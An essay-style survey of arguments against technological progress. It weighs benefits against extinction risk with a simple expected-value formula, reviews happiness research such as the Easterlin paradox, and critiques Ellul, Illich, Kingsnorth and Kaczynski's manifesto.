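# Reasons for opposing technological progress: doubted benefits, inevitable catastrophe, and the case for restricting only some technologies

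## What a case against technological progress has to show

Opposition to technology is the view that some technology, or technological development in general, does more harm than good, and that people should therefore slow, stop or undo it. Its best-known adherents are the Luddites, English textile workers of the early nineteenth century who smashed the gig mills and shearing frames that owners were bringing into their trade. Later critics had broader targets. In 1972 the Club of Rome, an international circle of scientists, officials and businessmen, warned in *The Limits to Growth* that population and industry could not grow indefinitely. In 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with risks from powerful technologies, called for a pause in AI development. In *Existential Risk and Growth*, Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024) treat both as instances of the same worry, that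 the survival of civilization may require slower development.

These cases differ in scope. A person can oppose one technology without objecting to the rest. General opposition is the view that society should slow, stop or reverse technological development as a whole. Targeted restriction would let most technology go ahead while governments limit, delay or ban a few unusually dangerous kinds. Its supporters worry mainly about engineered pandemics and extinction caused by AI.

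According to *Notes toward a Neo-Luddite Manifesto* (1990), neo-Luddites "are not anti-technology", and they favour solar, wind and water power under community control. Yet they also want to dismantle nuclear, chemical, genetic engineering, electromagnetic and computer technologies, along with television. Although this list names particular technologies, dismantling them all would leave very little of modern research and industry, so the position is much closer to general opposition than the disclaimer suggests.

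Whether speeding up progress would be good is a separate question from whether progress is better than stasis. Forethought's *On the Value of Advancing Progress* (2024) includes a thought experiment in which a burst of activity puts science, technology, the economy and moral norms one year ahead of where they would have been, and they stay a year ahead from then on. Someone can think stasis would be a disaster and still see no reason to bring progress forward in this way.

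### Benefits compared with what

The baseline benefits of technology are the gains in welfare that further technology would bring if no catastrophe occurred. Critics of progress measure gains against at least three points of comparison: life before farming, when everyone lived by hunting and gathering; life before industry, when most people worked the land; and life today. The choice of comparison can change the conclusion, since one can consistently hold that farming made people's lives worse and that industry later made them better. Only the comparison with today matters for deciding what to do next, because eight billion people cannot return to foraging or to life as it was in 1700.

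Whether past progress was good or bad does not settle whether further progress will be. The average gain over two centuries may be high even if the yearly gain is falling. In the economist Matt Clancy's more realistic model of health, from *The Returns to Science In the Presence of Technological Risks* (2023), medical progress slows and life expectancy gradually levels off, in line with official American forecasts. Historians have argued in detail that progress raised the quality of life, but as Forethought points out, that research has no bearing on whether progress will also hasten human extinction. The historical record could not include a human extinction, because no one would have survived to write it. Past harms are similarly limited as evidence against further progress. For example, the misery of early mill towns is poor evidence about whether the next vaccine will do harm.

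### The comparison

For anyone who judges technology by its consequences, the dispute comes down to one line:

value of another year of progress = B − (p × F)

B is the baseline benefit of that year, meaning everything its discoveries would add to human welfare, then and later, if there were no catastrophe. The year also adds p to extinction risk, which is the probability that humanity dies out over a stated period. F is the value of the future that extinction would destroy, so the expected loss is pF.

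B and F need a common unit, and a convenient one, from Clancy, is the total welfare over one year of everyone alive today. He values a healthy year of life at 2 units of utility, so eight billion people have 16 billion units a year. An F of 1,000 means the future is as valuable as a thousand years of the world as it is now. Higher incomes increase welfare, but far less than proportionally. With Clancy's utility function, a tenfold rise in income raises the value of a year of life from 2 units to about 4.3, so fewer than 500 years at ten times today's income would also give an F of 1,000.

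The quantity p is the probability of extinction with the extra year of progress minus the probability without it. It therefore excludes dangers humanity would face anyway, such as asteroids. It can be negative if a year's discoveries protect people more than they endanger them.

F is the term people know least about. Clancy mentions the economist Tyler Cowen, who expects about ten billion people to keep living on Earth for centuries, but not for 50,000 years. Clancy also considers a one-in-a-trillion chance that humans colonize the galaxy, multiply a billionfold and last for billions of years. That chance alone is worth at least a million years of present world welfare, if distant people's welfare counts in full. F depends as much on ethics as on forecasting. On a person-affecting view, only the good of people who exist or will exist anyway matters, and creating additional people adds nothing.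 Extinction soon would then mainly destroy the remaining years of people now alive, and F would fall to a few dozen.

General opponents dispute different parts of the sum. Some hold that B is zero or negative, because progress does not make life better. Others grant the benefits but hold that p is large and that nobody can lower it without stopping development. They need both parts of that claim, because if p is large but society can lower it by other means, the sensible response is to use those means.

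Doubts about B do not make a complete case either. Suppose B is −0.01, so another year of progress would make life slightly worse, and F is 1,000. The year would still be worth having if it cut extinction risk by more than 0.001 percentage points. A critic of the benefits must therefore also address risk, if only to argue that technology does not reduce it.

Supporters of targeted restriction calculate the same sum separately for each technology and would restrict those with a strongly negative total. In a dispute about pace, the terms compare a faster pace with a slower one. B is what people gain from having discoveries sooner, and p is the change in risk from hurrying.

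### An illustrative example

These numbers are invented, only to show the arithmetic. Suppose B is 0.02, so that another year of progress is worth 2% of a year of present world welfare, or about a week of ordinary life for everyone. Suppose also that F is 1,000. The year breaks even when p × 1,000 equals 0.02, so the break-even p is 0.002%, or 1 in 50,000.

We can divide the year's output into two bundles. The safe bundle (better batteries, hardier crops, cancer drugs) has a benefit of 0.018 and adds no extinction risk. The dangerous bundle, which might include new techniques for engineering viruses, has a benefit of 0.002 and adds a 0.005% extinction risk. Its expected loss is 0.00005 × 1,000, or 0.05. The whole year is worth 0.02 − 0.05 = −0.03, but it would be worth +0.018 without the dangerous bundle.

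A general opponent and a supporter of targeted restriction can thus agree on every number here, including the total of −0.03. They disagree about whether anyone can have the safe bundle without the dangerous one. If the bundles come only together, the choice is between −0.03 and 0, so stopping everything is better. If they can be separated, stopping everything gives up 0.018 with no gain in safety.

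Forethought notes that if advancing everything is bad while advancing some parts is good, then advancing only the remaining parts is probably even worse. In the example, the dangerous bundle alone comes to −0.048. This is the reasoning behind differential technological development, the policy of speeding up protective technologies and slowing dangerous ones instead of changing the pace of all technology.

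The ranking of the options also depends heavily on F. The table keeps every other number fixed.

| F, in years of present world welfare | Everything goes ahead | Only the safe bundle goes ahead | Nothing goes ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | +0.019 | +0.018 | 0 |
| 100 | +0.015 | +0.018 | 0 |
| 1,000 | −0.03 | +0.018 | 0 |

If F is below 40, the benefits of even the dangerous bundle outweigh its risk. Between 40 and 400 they do not, but the year as a whole is still worth having, so people who cannot separate the bundles should accept both. Stopping everything is better than allowing everything only if F is above 400. The case for general opposition on grounds of risk therefore requires a more valuable future at stake (or a higher p) than the case for targeted restriction does, and it also requires that the bundles be inseparable.

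### Risk over time and the two senses of "inevitable"

The sum covers a single year, but arguments about catastrophe usually cover centuries. The hazard rate is the probability of catastrophe per unit of time, given survival so far. State risk is the risk humanity faces for as long as it stays in a given condition, such as possessing nuclear weapons. Transition risk is the risk it faces once, when people develop or introduce a new technology.

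EA Forum's *State vs. step risk*, which uses "step risk" for transition risk, traces the distinction to the philosopher Nick Bostrom and illustrates it with asteroids and AI. Asteroids are a state risk. Unless someone deflects it, an asteroid of a given size is more likely to have struck by 2030 than by 2029, so there is some reason to hurry out of the dangerous condition. The introduction of advanced AI is perhaps the clearest case of transition risk. The total danger does not generally depend on how long the transition takes, so there is no general presumption for haste or for delay.

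An existential catastrophe is extinction or any other event that permanently destroys most of humanity's future potential. Trammell and Aschenbrenner use the term a little more strictly, to mean extinction or an equally complete and permanent loss of welfare.

They also give an exact condition for catastrophe to be certain. Add up the hazard rate over all future time and call the total X. The probability that humanity never suffers such a catastrophe is e^(−X), which is above zero only if X is finite. Some invented rates show what this involves. At a constant 0.1% a year, humanity has about a 37% chance of lasting 1,000 years and about one chance in 22,000 of lasting 10,000. No constant rate, however small, allows survival for ever. But if the rate starts at 0.1% and halves every century, X comes to only 0.2, and the chance of avoiding catastrophe for good is about 82%. A limited period of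 unusually high risk, after which risk falls if humanity survives, is a time of perils. (Clancy reserves the phrase for dangers from engineered viruses.)

One thing people may mean by calling catastrophe inevitable is that it is certain, or nearly so, if technological development continues. This is conditional inevitability. Bostrom's *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* describes a possibility of this type, in which civilization is almost certain to be devastated by default once technology reaches some level. But "by default" means that civilization might avoid devastation without stopping technological development, and devastation may fall short of extinction. The hypothesis therefore does not by itself show that technological progress in general should be opposed.

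Unconditional inevitability, the claim that catastrophe will come whatever anyone does about technology, gives no reason to oppose progress unless progress brings the catastrophe nearer. If humanity is certain to die out in any case, another year of progress adds nothing to the probability of catastrophe, so p is zero and only B remains. If progress does bring the date nearer, the harm is the years lost, which may be far smaller than F.

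### Objections that do not fit the sum

Some opponents reject the calculation itself. A person who thinks that altering a crop's genes violates something sacred, or that a technology infringes people's rights or autonomy, can oppose it without claiming that B is small or p is large. Psychologists call this kind of choice a taboo trade-off. *Climate solution or corporate co-optation?* explains, in discussing agricultural gene editing, that people who find the question itself morally repugnant may refuse to choose between the options.

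Such refusals appear to be common, at least in surveys about food. In *Evidence for Absolute Moral Opposition to Genetically Modified Food*, Scott, Inbar and Rozin surveyed a sample of Americans representative by gender, age and income. Of these, 64% opposed genetic modification, and 71% of the opponents agreed that the authorities should prohibit it no matter the risks and benefits. In *Moral Opposition to Genetically Engineered Food*, Inbar, Scott and Rozin later found the same insensitivity to consequences among 93.1% of opponents in France and 87.4% in Germany.

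Researchers disagree about how literally to take these answers. *No Absolutism Here* (2016), a reply to the American survey, points out that people who call modified food immoral also tend to believe that it causes widespread disease and environmental damage. Someone who believes this would expect to lose very little by agreeing to a ban "no matter the benefits". The true share of absolute opponents could well be lower than 71%, and these are views about only one technology. Still, a person who sincerely believes that a practice is wrong in itself has ruled it out before weighing its consequences, so a better estimate of B, p or F gives that person no reason to reconsider.

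## Whether progress has made people's lives better

Most opponents of technology weigh its consequences, and the simplest argument they can make is that progress has not made people's lives better. This claim is about human wellbeing, so animal suffering and loss of autonomy are separate objections.

### Survival and income

Almost nobody disputes the gains in survival. About 43% of all children born around 1800 died before the age of five, compared with just under 4% today. The historian James Riley estimated that global life expectancy at birth was about 29 years in 1800. The United Nations estimates that it was about 46 in 1950 and is about 73 now.

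The older figures are much less certain than the recent ones. Sweden has national records of births and deaths from the mid-eighteenth century. Historians have used parish registers to reconstruct English life expectancy back to 1541, and it mostly stayed between 30 and 40 years until the nineteenth century. Estimates for the whole world in 1800 are extrapolated from a handful of countries like these. The United Nations series covers nearly every country from 1950, but many poor countries had no complete register of deaths, so demographers had to rely on surveys and censuses. Still, an error of several percentage points in the figure for 1800 would be small compared with a tenfold fall.

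The poverty series is weaker. The World Bank's estimates, based on household surveys, go back only to 1981. They put about two-fifths of humanity in extreme poverty in 1990 and about a tenth today. Economic historians have extended the series back to 1820 and usually conclude that at least three-quarters of people were extremely poor then, but they had to use rough estimates of national income. The anthropologist Jason Hickel objects that such estimates leave out much of what people obtained without money from common land, forests and rivers. A family that lost its land and went to work for wages could look richer in the accounts while eating less. His objection is strong for the nineteenth century but weaker for the fall since 1990, because the surveys try to count food that households grow for themselves.

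People may of course live longer and own more without enjoying their lives more, and the sceptics' best modern evidence is about enjoyment.

### The Easterlin paradox

In 1974 the economist Richard Easterlin pointed out that richer people report being happier than poorer people in the same country, but that Americans as a whole had not become lastingly happier as their country grew richer. The American surveys, the only long series he had, showed happiness rising and then falling. He later found no lasting gain in happiness in Japan between 1958 and 1987, while real income per head rose about fivefold.

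Easterlin's co-author O'Connor (2026), in *The Easterlin Paradox*, defends a narrower, modern version of the paradox, which holds that countries whose economies grow faster over the long term do not gain happiness faster. Happiness here means how people judge their lives as a whole, usually on a scale from 0 to 10. Average happiness can rise without contradicting the paradox, and O'Connor reports that it did rise over long periods in most countries. A sceptic therefore cannot cite the paradox as proof that people are no happier than their grandparents were.

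Betsey Stevenson and Justin Wolfers, also economists, replied in 2008 that Easterlin had taken a failure to find a statistically significant relationship as proof that none existed. Using data from more countries, they found that happiness and income rose together over time. They attributed the flat trend in Japanese happiness to changes in the survey questions, and noted that much of the growth in American incomes had gone to a minority of households.

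Easterlin answers that a study needs at least ten years of data, and preferably a full business cycle. Happiness falls in a recession and rises again in the recovery, so a study covering a few years will find that income and happiness move together even if growth has no lasting effect. In 2010 he and several colleagues applied the longer test to 37 countries, rich and poor. According to USC Dornsife, his college at the University of Southern California, they found that people's sense of wellbeing within a country does not rise with income over the long term. Easterlin and O'Connor extended the test in 2022 to as many as 123 countries. The philosopher Michael Plant, who reviewed the exchange in a talk to advocates of progress, judges in *Will faster economic growth make us happier?* (2022) that Easterlin has the stronger case.

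Whether faster growth goes with rising happiness depends on which countries are included. Easterlin and O'Connor exclude 13 countries in transition from communism, where surveys began only after the economy had collapsed. With these countries included, faster growth does go with rising happiness. There is a good reason to exclude them. In Slovenia, for example, pollsters missed the collapse and recorded only the recovery, during which the government and much of society also changed. O'Connor adds that among the 13 countries, faster growth did not bring a faster recovery in happiness. This supports his case, but 13 countries is a small sample, and the overall result is less secure because it depends on excluding them.

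The size of the estimated relationship matters as much as its statistical significance. Citing the 2022 study, Plant reports that an extra percentage point of annual growth would take 1,000 years to raise average life satisfaction by one point in the World Values Survey, and 500 years in the Gallup World Poll. O'Connor reports that the largest relationship in the same study implies a one-point rise in about 100 years.

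An extra percentage point of growth is a small change, so even a gain that takes 100 years is not necessarily negligible. The undisputed gap in life satisfaction between rich and poor countries gives a comparison. Galbraith, Barrington-Leigh and colleagues (2024), in *High life satisfaction reported among small-scale societies with low incomes*, cite Gallup figures in which no country with income per head below $4,500 averaged more than 5.5 out of 10, and only countries above $40,000 averaged more than 7. A country that grows one percentage point faster than another takes about 220 years to become nine times as rich. If it moved from 5.5 to 7 in that time, it would gain a point roughly every 150 years. By this rough reckoning, O'Connor's largest estimate is at least as large as the cross-country gap suggests, while the 500-year and 1,000-year estimates are well below it. The data do not yet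 show much about which estimate is nearer the truth.

Founders Pledge, a charity that advises entrepreneurs on their giving, accepts that extra income raises life satisfaction less than people might expect, but disputes that growth is therefore a poor way to make people happier. If faster growth raised life satisfaction by one point per century, nobody would notice the gain of 0.01 points a year, but everyone in the country would receive it and it would accumulate. After 30 years, a country of 100 million people would be 0.3 points happier on average, equivalent to raising 10 million people by three points each.

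Plant was arguing against Tyler Cowen, who holds that people who want more progress should mainly try to raise the long-run growth rate. Plant reasons that if growth does little for average wellbeing, governments should measure wellbeing directly and pay for whatever improves it. His tentative list includes mental health care, job security and cleaner air. A better treatment for depression would be among the best kinds of technological progress by this standard, so his argument is about priorities and doesn't support opposing technological progress in general.

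#### Poor countries

O'Connor rejects the common compromise that money increases happiness up to some threshold, so that growth still helps the poor. In the 2022 study, the relationship between growth and happiness was weaker in 71 less-developed countries than in developed ones, and insignificant in both. Nigeria's income per head more than quintupled between 1990 and 2012 while life satisfaction fell. Happiness stagnated in India during rapid growth, and rose only modestly in Brazil while income more than doubled.

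O'Connor sets aside South Africa and Russia, where happiness did rise with income, because apartheid and communism ended there at about the same time. This is reasonable, but Nigeria also went through large political changes in those years, and he accepts its decline without making the same allowance. Plant is more cautious and calls the evidence for poor countries less decisive. He also cites research by his own organisation, the Happier Lives Institute, in which cash transfers to very poor people produced a small gain in wellbeing that lasted several years.

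#### Growth and technology

The paradox is a claim about economic growth, which is a poor stand-in for technology because technologies cross borders. Easterlin himself held that life expectancy rose as sanitation and medical knowledge spread from country to country, regardless of how fast each economy grew. If a vaccine made people happier in slow-growing and fast-growing countries alike, a comparison of growth rates would miss the gain. The paradox could therefore be correct about growth and still be weak evidence about whether technology improves life.

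### Adaptation, comparison and the answer scale

Easterlin's main explanations are adaptation and comparison. With adaptation, people get used to a higher income and raise their expectations to match. With comparison, they judge their income by what others have, so a rise for everyone does not make them more satisfied. Researchers can distinguish the two by studying communities where only some people become richer. If people adapt, those who became richer should lose their gain in satisfaction within a few years. If they compare, the gain should last as long as they stay ahead, and their neighbours should become less satisfied.

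The available tests do not give a clear answer. Galbraith and colleagues tested whether village wealth affects life satisfaction after accounting for each household's own wealth. They could not rule out either a loss from having richer neighbours or a gain from living in a richer place. Studies of accident victims suggest that people usually adapt only partially. A famous 1978 paper found that people paralysed in accidents were significantly less happy than the comparison group, although it is often said to show that they soon become as happy as before.

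Growth may also bring harms that cancel its benefits, such as pollution, congestion and weaker social ties. If so, the effect of growth should depend on how a society handles those harms. O'Connor cites a study of 46 countries between 1981 and 2012 in which growth was more likely to accompany rising happiness where income inequality was not rising and social trust was not falling. If this pattern is causal, the remedy is social policy rather than slower technological progress.

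All of these explanations take the scores at face value. It is also possible that people have become happier and have started marking more strictly. Prati and Senik (2026), in *Is It Possible to Raise National Happiness?*, call this rescaling and set out exactly how it differs from adaptation. Let c be a person's circumstances, a the level the person aspires to, h the satisfaction the person feels, and f the way the person turns that feeling into a score. Then:

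adaptation: score = f(h(c, a))

rescaling: score = f(h(c), a)

Under adaptation, higher aspirations reduce satisfaction itself, whereas under rescaling, satisfaction rises as circumstances improve and aspirations affect only the score a person reports. Either process can keep scores flat through decades of improvement, and Prati and Senik acknowledge that no study has definitively separated the two.

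Prati and Senik's own method uses memory. In 1959 Americans rated their lives, on average, at 6.58 on a ladder from the worst possible life (0) to the best possible life (10). In 1964 they rated their current lives at 6.81 and their lives five years earlier at 5.92, lower than the rating they gave in 1959. Part of the gap is due to faulty memory. To estimate that part, Prati and Senik asked other Americans about their lives twice within two weeks, too short a time for the scale to change much, and found that people marked down the recent past by 0.12. Adding this to 5.92 gives 6.04. If the bottom of the ladder stayed fixed, the ladder had stretched by about 9% (6.58 ÷ 6.04 ≈ 1.09), so the 6.81 of 1964 equals about 7.4 on the 1959 scale.

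Prati and Senik repeated this procedure over ten five-year periods and estimated satisfaction in 2008 at 17.2 steps on the 1959 ladder. By this estimate, Americans were about two and a half times as satisfied in 2008 as in 1959. In another version, in which the whole ladder moves up without stretching, their satisfaction roughly doubled. The scores people gave rose only from 6.58 to 7.28, and the rise coincided with switches from one survey to another.

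Such large gains are hard to take literally. The method assumes that people remember how satisfied they were and rate it on the scale they use today. Easterlin thought that people instead recall their old circumstances and judge them by their present aspirations. If he was right, people who are richer than five years ago will rate the past lower even if they have not become happier, and the corrected line will rise with income almost automatically. The two-week experiment cannot rule this out, because circumstances barely change in two weeks. However, Prati and Senik repeated the calculation with a memory bias of 0.6, five times their estimate, and still found a rise.

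Their results for bad times are more persuasive. Ukrainians reported about the same life satisfaction in 2023 as in 2018, before the full-scale Russian invasion. Germans reported slightly higher satisfaction in the first year of the pandemic than in the years before it. Taken at face value, these scores would mean that war and lockdown did not lower average life satisfaction. The corrected scores fall in Ukraine and, for 2020, in Germany. In surveys that followed the same people over time, observable life events explained 1.5 to 2 times as much of the variation in satisfaction after the correction. Most respondents also said that what they meant by 0 and 10 had changed somewhat.

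Plant had considered rescaling in 2022 and thought it unlikely to be large. His evidence included an earlier study by Prati and Senik, which he read as showing that individuals keep the same scale throughout their lives, and a poll in which nearly all Americans rated the word "perfect" as 10 out of 10. But agreement at one time about what "perfect" means does not show that a perfect life in 1959 would still have earned a 10 in 2008. The newer work makes flat scores much weaker evidence of flat wellbeing than they seemed a few years ago, though it does not refute the paradox.

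### People with little money

Surveys of small-scale societies avoid some of these problems, because they compare people who live very differently at the same time. Galbraith and colleagues interviewed 2,966 people at 19 sites in 18 countries, including Tuareg in Algeria, Tsimane' in Bolivia and Tibetans in China. The people at these sites depended directly on farming, fishing, herding or foraging, and only 64% of households had received any cash during the study period. Average life satisfaction was 6.8 out of 10. Four sites averaged more than 8, as high as the richest countries. The highest average was 8.6, among farmers in the western highlands of Guatemala, and the lowest was 5.1, in Chiredzi, Zimbabwe.

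This is good evidence that people can be satisfied with very little money. It is weaker evidence that these people's way of life produces more satisfaction than an industrial one, because of problems with wording, interviewing and selection.

Galbraith and colleagues asked how satisfied people were with their lives, while Gallup uses the ladder question. People give higher answers to the satisfaction question, by an average of one point across countries covered by both the Gallup poll and the latest World Values Survey, which asks about satisfaction. The gap tends to be larger at low incomes. Subtracting one point from the villages' 6.8 leaves 5.8, which is still above every country with income per head below $4,500 in the Gallup figures, but by much less. In the World Values Survey, income and satisfaction show no significant relationship across countries, so part of the contrast between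 the villages and the rest of the world comes from the choice of question.

Interviewers also had to adapt the question. At most sites they explained it further, at six they used a line that people could point to, and at four they gave examples of good and bad experiences. Galbraith and colleagues found no statistically significant difference between the sites that used these aids and those that did not, and concluded that the method had not produced the high scores. But interviewers gave examples at only four sites, so a real effect could easily go undetected. Those sites averaged 5.8 and the others 7.1, a difference almost as large as the gap between poor and rich countries in the Gallup data.

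A related problem is that at each site, one research partner was responsible for the interviews. Differences between villages explained far more of the variation in satisfaction than household wealth did, and Galbraith and colleagues take this as a sign that trust, social support and other things without a price matter greatly. They may well be right, but differences in translation or interviewing style would also appear as differences between sites. In Kumbungu, Ghana, the average was 5.5 and the typical spread only half a point, so nearly everyone must have answered 5 or 6. It seems unlikely that 174 people were so nearly equal in satisfaction, and more likely that they shared an idea of what a proper answer was.

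How the sample was selected also matters. The researchers chose the sites for a project on local knowledge of climate change, avoided villages with unusual circumstances, and interviewed only heads of households. The interviews did not include people who had moved to the city or died. These communities also had not rejected modern technology. The researchers estimated household wealth from possessions such as motorbikes, refrigerators and mobile phones. Within the villages, richer households tended to be slightly more satisfied.

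Evidence from people who still forage is thinner. In *Subjective Happiness Among Polish and Hadza People*, Frackowiak, Oleszkiewicz and colleagues (2020) questioned 145 Hadza, members of a hunter-gatherer people in northern Tanzania, and 156 Poles from a provincial town. The Hadza were much happier, averaging 5.83 on a seven-point scale, and their happiness did not fall with age as it did among the Poles. But the gap is far smaller when the Hadza are compared with other samples, since published averages on the same scale were 5.62 for an American sample and 5.68 for a Mexican one. The researchers recruited Hadza participants through one another, so the sample was not random, and the scale's four questions did not work in quite the same way in the two groups.

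Other studies have had less cheerful results. In *Happy just because*, a study of three Indigenous societies, average life satisfaction was only slightly above neutral. People most often explained their satisfaction by their health, which modern medicine can clearly improve, and less often by their social life.

### From foraging to farming

Comparisons with the lives of foragers 10,000 years ago, before farming, rely on bones and teeth. The best-known sceptic is the biologist Jared Diamond, whose 1987 essay on agriculture is called *The Worst Mistake in the History of the Human Race*. It argues that early farmers gave up a varied diet for a few starchy crops, risked famine when one of them failed, and lived in crowded settlements where infections spread easily.

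His main evidence came from skeletons. In Greece and Turkey, average male height fell from about 175 cm at the end of the last ice age to about 160 cm by 3000 BC. At Dickson Mounds in Illinois, people took up intensive maize farming around AD 1150. Archaeologists found that skeletons from after the change had nearly 50% more defects in tooth enamel, which form when a child is ill or malnourished, and four times as many signs of anaemia. Estimated life expectancy at birth fell from 26 years to 19.

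Skeletons can give a misleading picture of a population's health, as the anthropologist James Wood and his colleagues argued in 1992, because a disease marks the bones only if the person lives with it for some time. Suppose that an infection kills half the children in one village within days, while better-fed children in another village survive it and grow up with marked bones. The second village's cemetery will contain more damaged bones, although its people were healthier. Average age at death can also mislead. If farmers had more children than foragers did, a larger share of the dead would be children, and the average would fall even if everyone's chances of survival had not changed.

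Height is less open to these objections, but it depends on ancestry as well as nutrition, and farming often arrived with migrants. In 2022, Stephanie Marciniak and colleagues accounted for ancestry by comparing the skeletons of 167 prehistoric Europeans with the heights that their DNA predicted. Relative to earlier foragers, early farmers were almost 4 cm shorter than predicted. The shortfall shrank over the following millennia. This is much better evidence than Diamond had, and it suggests that early farming in Europe did harm people's health, though by less than the Greek and Turkish figures imply.

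This does not show that foragers lived well by modern standards. The anthropologists Michael Gurven and Hillard Kaplan compiled death rates for recent foraging peoples and found that only about 57% of children reached the age of 15. Life expectancy at birth in these groups ranged from 21 to 37 years. Many who survived childhood reached old age, which helps to explain why visitors found them healthy, but parents could expect several of their children to die. Diamond's case is strongest when foraging is compared with the farming villages that replaced it, and much weaker when foraging is compared with the modern world, where life expectancy is 73.

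Diamond's account also explains why farming spread if it made people less healthy. An acre of crops feeds many more people than an acre of wild land, so farmers outnumbered foragers and took their territory. For thousands of years afterward, better techniques increased the population but brought each person only small gains. Since about 1800, output has grown faster than population, and in most countries families have chosen to have fewer children as they became richer. The process that left the average person worse off under farming has therefore largely stopped, so the agricultural revolution is a poor guide to the effects of new technology now.

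### Harm, no gain, or smaller gains

Sceptics often move between claiming that progress has done harm, that it has done nothing for happiness, and that further progress will do less good than past progress did. Some of these claims have much stronger evidence than others.

Progress has sometimes done harm, most clearly in early European farming, where the harm lasted for many generations. Nothing comparable appears in the figures for survival or poverty over the last two centuries. Plant mentions an argument that depression is rising because modern people are sedentary, short of sleep and socially isolated. He is unsure how this fits with the rise in average happiness, but suggests that both could be true if happiness has become more unequal. That possibility deserves study, but so far it is a conjecture about one part of wellbeing.

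Flat happiness scores show that progress has done nothing for happiness only if a score of 7 means the same now as it did in the 1950s, and Prati and Senik have given good reason to doubt that. The scores also leave out the length of life. Surveys record how satisfied living people are, so a child who died at two has no score. Even if the average year of life were only as happy as in 1800, a newborn could now expect about two and a half times as many years. Few parents would ignore that difference, though someone who cares only about the average quality of a year could.

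The sceptics' mildest claim, that further progress will do less good than past progress, is also their best supported, at least for early death. The fall in child mortality from 43% to 4% saved 39 children in every hundred, and further reductions can save at most four more. In the richest countries, about four children in a thousand now die before age five, and preventing all those deaths would add only about four months to life expectancy. Large gains would have to come from progress against the diseases of old age, which has been slower.

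The happiness data support this claim less than people often suppose. Across countries, happiness rises by about the same amount each time income doubles, so an extra thousand dollars adds less happiness for the rich than for the poor. But an economy growing at a steady 2% doubles every 35 years whether it is rich or poor, and on this pattern each doubling would add about as much happiness as the last. The time series that O'Connor relies on do not show larger gains in poor countries either.

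Smaller gains still improve lives, and in much of the world the gains could still be large. Most children who die before age five live in poor countries, and existing vaccines, clean water and basic medical care would save many of them. Spreading existing technology matters more for these children than inventing new technology, but new inventions also help. Malaria kills hundreds of thousands of young children a year, and the World Health Organization first recommended a malaria vaccine for wide use only in 2021.

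## Objections from freedom, unequal gains and harm to animals

A person can accept that technology has improved survival, income and average human welfare and still object to it for reasons that the baseline benefit B leaves out. B is the total welfare of all human beings. It does not include whether people control their own lives, whether those who gained did so at the expense of others, or what happened to animals.

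### Tools that come to set people's ends

Most people think of technologies as tools, good or bad according to how someone uses them. The French sociologist Jacques Ellul thought this was a mistake. Ellul (1964), in *The Technological Society*, wrote about "technique", by which he meant any method that people adopt because it is the most efficient. The word covers bureaucracy, advertising and police files as well as machines. His argument can be set out in four steps:

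1. Once people know the most efficient way to do something, they adopt it, whatever else they value.
2. Each new method causes problems that people solve with further methods, so techniques multiply without anyone choosing the direction.
3. As the means multiply, people lose sight of the purposes they originally had.
4. People therefore end up serving goals that their techniques require instead of goals of their own.

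Cars are a good example of the second step. According to *Technique and Control*, a study of Ellul's sociology, the car brought sprawl, congestion and accidents, and governments responded by building motorways that often led to more congestion. Ellul thought that in traditional societies, by contrast, techniques changed slowly and a community could alter or reject a new tool.

The first step is too strong. Ellul himself noted that companies hold back better machines until the old ones have paid for themselves, and use patents to protect inferior products. If profit can override efficiency, law and custom presumably can too. His conclusion also gives little guidance. He called it vanity to pretend that anyone could check or guide the technical world, and if he was right, nobody can stop it either. The New Atlantis' *Confronting the Technological Society* argues that it is unfair to call him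 a doomsayer, because his work as a whole has a message of freedom and hope, but that message is not a programme for ending technology.

In *Tools for Conviviality* (1973), the Austrian-born social critic Ivan Illich proposed a test for telling good tools from bad ones. He called a tool convivial if people can use it for their own purposes, as often or as seldom as they like, without forcing it on anyone else. He thought the telephone passed this test. A tool fails if it creates what he called a radical monopoly, in which one kind of product removes the alternatives to itself, as cars do when shops and jobs move too far away to reach on foot. In *Energy and Equity* (1974), Illich calculated that a typical American man spent 1,600 hours a year driving his car, looking after it and earning the money to pay for it, and travelled 7,500 miles, which is less than five miles an hour. The figure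 leaves out the value of reaching places too far to walk to, and the hours fall as wages rise, but it does include time that drivers rarely count. Illich favoured bicycles and low speed limits, so his argument supports restricting particular tools.

In *Against the Machine* (2025), the English writer Paul Kingsnorth returned to a much broader target, which he calls the Machine. According to *The Cassandra of 'The Machine'*, a review in The New Atlantis, he variously describes it as a human tendency that power and circumstance have made concrete, a new god, and the force behind the economy, and he traces its beginnings to ancient Egypt. The reviewer finds some of these claims "too vague to call either correct or incorrect", but still takes the warning seriously because a slow loss may become certain only when it is too late to act. That is a reason to investigate, though it applies equally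 to every vague alarm. If the Machine is an urge to control that is as old as civilization, getting rid of recent inventions would not get rid of it. Kingsnorth's alternative is a life of tradition, prayer and attachment to a place. People could live this way without stopping anyone else's research, provided they remain free to refuse the tools.

### Kaczynski's manifesto

Ted Kaczynski, a former mathematics professor, denied that anyone could keep that freedom. Between 1978 and 1995 he murdered three people and wounded 23 with bombs, most of which he sent by post. He then threatened to kill more people unless newspapers printed his manifesto, *Industrial Society and Its Future*. The Washington Post (1995) published it on the advice of the FBI, which hoped a reader would recognise the author. Members of his family did. He died in prison in 2023.

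The manifesto's central idea is the "power process". People need goals that take effort, they need to reach a reasonable share of them, and most need to direct the effort themselves, alone or in a small group. Kaczynski divided human drives into those that people can satisfy with minimal effort, those that take serious effort, and those that they cannot satisfy however hard they try. Only the middle group exercises the power process. He argued that industrial society empties it. Food and shelter now require little more than obedience at work, while security depends on distant officials and companies that no ordinary person can influence. From this he reasoned as follows:

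1. People need to pursue real goals by their own effort.
2. Industrial society leaves most people too few such goals and too little control over how they pursue them.
3. Substitutes, which he called surrogate activities, do not fully meet the need.
4. Nobody can reform the system, because its good and bad parts depend on one another and every compromise gives up more freedom.
5. People should therefore destroy the industrial system.

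Research on motivation gives the first premise some support. The psychologists Edward Deci and Richard Ryan have argued since the 1980s that people need to feel competent and to feel that they are acting by their own choice, and many studies link both feelings to wellbeing. Unemployed people are also less satisfied with their lives than their loss of income alone would explain.

The third premise is much weaker. Kaczynski identifies a surrogate activity by imagining that the person pursuing it had to spend most of the day getting food and shelter through varied and interesting work. If the person would not then feel seriously deprived without the goal, the goal is artificial. He thinks this is true of science, art, sport and most careers. But hunter-gatherers also make music and ornaments and tell long stories, and much of this would be artificial by the same test. The test also doesn't show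 that artificial goals leave people unfulfilled. Kaczynski argues that they do because scientists and runners are never satisfied and always move on to another problem or a longer distance, but this could just as well be a sign that they enjoy what they do.

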